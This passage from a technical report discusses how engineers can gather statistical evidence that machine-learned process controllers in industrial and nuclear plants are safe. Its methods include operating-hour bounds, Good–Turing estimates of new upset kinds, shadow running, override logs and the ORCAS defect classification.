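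A rate of one per 100,000 hours means one event in about 11 years. Showing that the rate is no higher than this takes 300,000 event-free hours, or 34 years at one plant. A single dangerous event during that time would change the 3 in the formula to 4.7 and increase the required time to 54 years. Bye considers that nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. If that means per hour, the same event-free test would take about 340 years.

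Engineers can shorten the wait by adding up hours from several plants. If all ten of Liveline's lines had run non-stop under learned control for three years, they would have a total of about 263,000 hours, and the limit would be one event per 88,000 hours. The true total must be lower, since production lines stop and PID loops sometimes take over. Adding the hours also assumes the controllers are alike, although each product has its own controller.

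Operating hours are a poor measure of evidence about dangers that arise only in rare situations. UCA-3, the late switch from dilution to boration, can occur only when a planned power rise changes to a fall at short notice. If that happens ten times a year, four years of operation contain 35,000 hours but only 40 tests of the controller. If the controller passes all 40, the upper limit on its chance of failure at the next reversal is still about 7%.

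An accident-free record also reflects the whole plant, including its operators and safeguards. If the conventional controller in Darmstadt stops every unsafe command in time, the network will never have an accident, however many unsafe commands the learned controller gives. Engineers have to count how often the conventional controller takes over to find out how often the learned controller gives unsafe commands.

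### Retraining and plant changes

Operating hours are evidence about the version of the controller that was running at the time. According to Yokogawa's customer story, a new version with "even higher stability" started at Yokkaichi in April 2022, so the 840 hours of the first trial were run on an earlier version. According to Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, however, the same model could stay in use after the plant was changed during a maintenance shutdown. Both may be true if the old model could have continued but the engineers chose to improve it, or if the two accounts refer to different shutdowns. Staff were working on a further version when Yokogawa interviewed them, so the four years may cover several versions.

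Other controllers change much faster. Luo and colleagues retrained theirs every day, so no version controlled the plant for more than about 24 hours. If a version ran that long without a dangerous event, the upper limit on its rate would be one event per eight hours. At Liveline, each product goes through an average of 3.2 retraining cycles per quarter, and 78% of retrained models pass their tests. If every model that passes goes into service, a version lasts about 880 hours on average, slightly longer than the Yokkaichi trial.

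Engineers could assess the retraining procedure rather than each version of the controller. All 1,100 hours of operation at one of the cooling sites would then count as evidence, provided the procedure keeps producing similar controllers. That assumption is reasonable while the plant and the data stay much the same, but one bad batch of data could produce a version unlike any before it.

Another approach is to give the earlier hours partial credit:

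T = hours of the current version + w × hours of earlier versions

Here w lies between 0 and 1. Suppose earlier versions ran for 30,000 hours and the current one has run for 2,000. Counting the earlier hours in full (w = 1) gives a limit of one event per 10,700 hours, w = 0.1 gives one per 1,700, and ignoring the earlier hours (w = 0) gives one per 670. The choice of w therefore affects the limit more than the next few months of operation will.

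Engineers can base w partly on evidence by running the old and new versions on the recorded plant states and listing every state in which their commands differ. Close agreement supports a high w for routine conditions, but the comparison can't cover states that the plant has never been in.

Changes to the plant can weaken the claim even if the controller stays the same. Luo and colleagues saw temperature sensors drift over months and then jump when technicians recalibrated them. Their controller had learned to correct for some of the error, and after a recalibration such a correction could be wrong until the next retraining. Changes to equipment or processes trigger 68% of the retraining at Liveline, and poor performance triggers the rest, so the plant and the controller often change at about the same time.

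### The chance that the next upset is of a new kind

Once a plant has recorded some upsets, engineers can estimate how much they have yet to see. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking, uses only the kinds of upset that have occurred exactly once:

chance that the next upset is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen once) / (upsets recorded)

Suppose a plant has recorded 30 upsets. Six kinds have occurred once, four kinds have occurred twice, and the other 16 upsets belong to three common kinds. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next upset will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen once divided by the total number of upsets, which is 6/30, or 20%.

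This works because an upset picked at random from the 30 has a 6 in 30 chance of being the only one of its kind, and the next upset is in nearly the same position relative to the 30 as that one is to the other 29. The next upset therefore has about a 6 in 30 chance of being a new kind. If the plant has about one upset a month, engineers can expect a new kind roughly every five months at first.

With only 30 upsets, the estimate in this example is rough. Its standard error is about 12 percentage points, so the true chance could be anywhere from close to zero to over 40%. The estimate also depends on how engineers sort the upsets. If they group two of the single upsets, a stuck boron meter and a drifting one, as "boron meter faults", only four kinds remain that have occurred once, and the estimate falls to 13%. Engineers should therefore settle the categories before they count.

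The estimate does not measure how serious a new kind of upset will be. It also assumes that future upsets will have the same mix of causes as past ones, but retraining can change that mix. A kind of upset that is new to the plant may already be on the hazard list.

Engineers can test the hazard list by comparing it with upsets that occurred after the analysts finished it. If 27 of 30 upsets match an entry, the list missed 10% of them, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 27%. This figure weights upsets by how often they happen, so a list could cover every common upset and still omit a rare one that damages the fuel.

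### Running a controller without authority

Engineers can gather experience without waiting for incidents by letting a controller compute commands that never reach the plant, then comparing them with what the operators or the conventional controller did. In the boron illustration, a command to dilute while xenon decays and the axial offset is towards the bottom would count as an instance of UCA-2, even though the command was not carried out.

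For six months, operators at ENEOS Materials reviewed the learned controller's recommendations and entered the ones they accepted. If the controller made one recommendation every 15 minutes, about as often as operators used to adjust the valves, it would have made about 17,500. The rejected recommendations would be an excellent source of possible unsafe actions, but neither company appears to have published how many there were or why operators rejected them.

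The method works less well for commands whose danger builds up. If the operators dilute early in a xenon build-up, the need for dilution disappears, and nobody learns whether the controller would have acted in time. The oscillation between boration and dilution can't develop either, because the controller's commands don't affect the plant. The Framatome study used DAgger to address a similar problem by letting the networks drive the simulated plant, but engineers can't do that on a real plant without giving the controller authority over it.

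### Logging overrides and near misses

Once a controller has authority, overrides are more frequent than accidents and easier to study. Gu and colleagues report one of the few published rates. When Liveline chooses between newly trained controllers, half the weight in the score is for how closely their set points match operators' past choices. In a six-month trial at one plant without this criterion, operators overrode 23% of 15 controllers, although all had met the accuracy and stability thresholds. The 23% can't be exact, since three controllers would be 20% and four would be 27%. Even with four, the 95% interval runs from 8% to 55%.

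An operator's override doesn't prove that a command was unsafe. The operators at Yokkaichi nearly stopped a controller whose unfamiliar valve movements turned out to be harmless. At Darmstadt, the learned controller constantly switched the heat store between charging and discharging and never used one of the two generators. Lademann and colleagues expect operators to be less willing to accept such behaviour, even from a controller that performs well.

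Liveline's scoring rule probably reduces overrides by favouring familiar commands. This may well make the lines safer, because operators understand what the controller is doing. But it also makes a low override rate harder to interpret, since operators are less likely to question a familiar command in the rare cases where it is wrong.

Engineers can separate unsafe commands from unfamiliar ones by starting a simulator in the plant state at the moment of the override and letting the learned controller continue to run the plant. If the simulated plant reaches a hazard, the override prevented an unsafe action. The log must cover enough of the preceding hours to reconstruct the starting state, because water or heat may already have been moving through the plant. A stop that the operator considered but did not make, like those at Yokkaichi, needs a separate log entry.

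Analysts can also measure near misses from plant data without relying on anyone's judgement. Suppose the boron controller lets the axial offset move more than 3 points from its reference 100 times in a year, and more than 4 points ten times. If each further point remains ten times rarer, the offset will pass the limit of 5 points about once a year. This estimate covers only the ordinary variation that produced the smaller deviations. A stuck boron meter could take the offset from 1 point to 6 with no series of near misses beforehand.

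### Revising the hazard analysis from plant data

A HAZOP team can use the same records to correct its analysis. For each deviation, such as "no flow" of borated water, plant data may show how often it occurred, what came before it and whether the alarm sounded in time. If the data show a deviation that the analysis doesn't list, the team should add it. The team should normally keep a listed deviation that has never occurred, because a few years without a rare event are weak evidence of how likely it is.

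Luo and colleagues did something similar with the limits on their cooling controller, although they did not carry out a HAZOP. Facility managers, Trane and the researchers had drawn up 59 limits on commands and 24 on measured quantities. The managers could easily recognise a bad situation but found it hard to list all such situations in advance. In operation, some limits turned out to conflict, and others ruled out commands that the conventional controller used routinely. By regularly comparing the two controllers' decisions, the team found the limits that were too strict and relaxed them.

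These corrections mostly concerned limits that were too strict, which are noticed quickly because the controller gets stuck or saves less energy. A limit that is missing or too loose may go unnoticed until the plant reaches a dangerous state. Plant data are therefore more useful for finding unnecessary limits than missing ones, unless someone also looks for near misses.

The team also made a checklist of the data problems at the first site for use at the second, where the review went much faster. The accident checklist in the Danish distillation study served the same purpose, but it was based on far more experience than a single site can provide.

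### ORCAS: sorting software defects by type of unsafe action

Software developers record far more defects than plants record accidents. At Idaho National Laboratory, Shorthill and colleagues use such records in a method called Orthogonal Defect Classification for Assessing Software (ORCAS). It links each class of programming defect, such as a wrong algorithm or a missing check, to the type of unsafe control action it would probably cause. The probability of a type then follows from the defects likely to remain after testing:

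P(type) = sum over defect classes of P(type | class) × F(class)

F(class) is the probability that a defect of that class remains in the software.

The researchers used 4,096 defect reports from three database programs, MongoDB, Cassandra and HBase. Two of them separately sorted 100 reports into the four types and agreed on 85. They then used a language-processing program, Lbl2Vec, which sorts documents by their similarity to chosen keywords. It gave the same answer as the researchers for 66 of the 85, and sorted the full set as follows, after they removed 570 unclear reports:

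| Type of unsafe action | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 1,673 | 47% |
| Given | 1,253 | 36% |
| Mistimed or in the wrong order | 419 | 12% |
| Wrong duration | 181 | 5% |

Sorting a report by hand takes 5 to 10 minutes, so the program saves a great deal of work. But it recognised only one of the five wrong-duration cases on which the researchers had agreed. In a second test, on defects in the driver-assistance software OpenPilot, it matched 63 of 86 reports overall but only two of the seven wrong-duration ones. Wrong-duration cases matter a great deal in a slow process like boron control, where a command has its full effect long after it ends. The keywords would also need replacing, because those for mistimed actions include "thread", "lock" and "sleep", which describe problems inside a computer rather than in a plant.

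The estimated links between defects and unsafe actions also vary. One table in the report gives a 53% chance that an algorithm defect leads to an action of the "given" type. A later table gives 14% from sorting by hand and 10% from Lbl2Vec. If software had a 1% chance of containing an algorithm defect and no other kind, the estimated probability of a "given" action would be 0.53%, 0.14% or 0.10%, depending on which figure is used. Shorthill and colleagues acknowledge that some uncertainties exceed 100% of the estimate.

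Some of the counts also conflict. Shorthill and colleagues list 800 of the 1,673 "withheld" reports as having checking defects, but the three sets of reports contain only 407 checking defects in total. The error may be in the text rather than the calculation, but anyone using the links should recompute them first.

Current language models could probably sort the reports more accurately than Lbl2Vec. But the reports cover only mistakes that programmers found during development, and they do not show how often a plant would enter the conditions that make those mistakes dangerous. Many faults of a learned controller would not appear in such reports at all. For example, a network trained on records with opposite signs for dilution can run on code with no bugs, and nobody would report a defect until someone noticed its behaviour. The four types may be more useful for sorting a plant's own log of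 overrides. If most overrides concerned commands that lasted too long, and the hazard analysis had few entries of that type, the analysts would know which part of their list to examine first.
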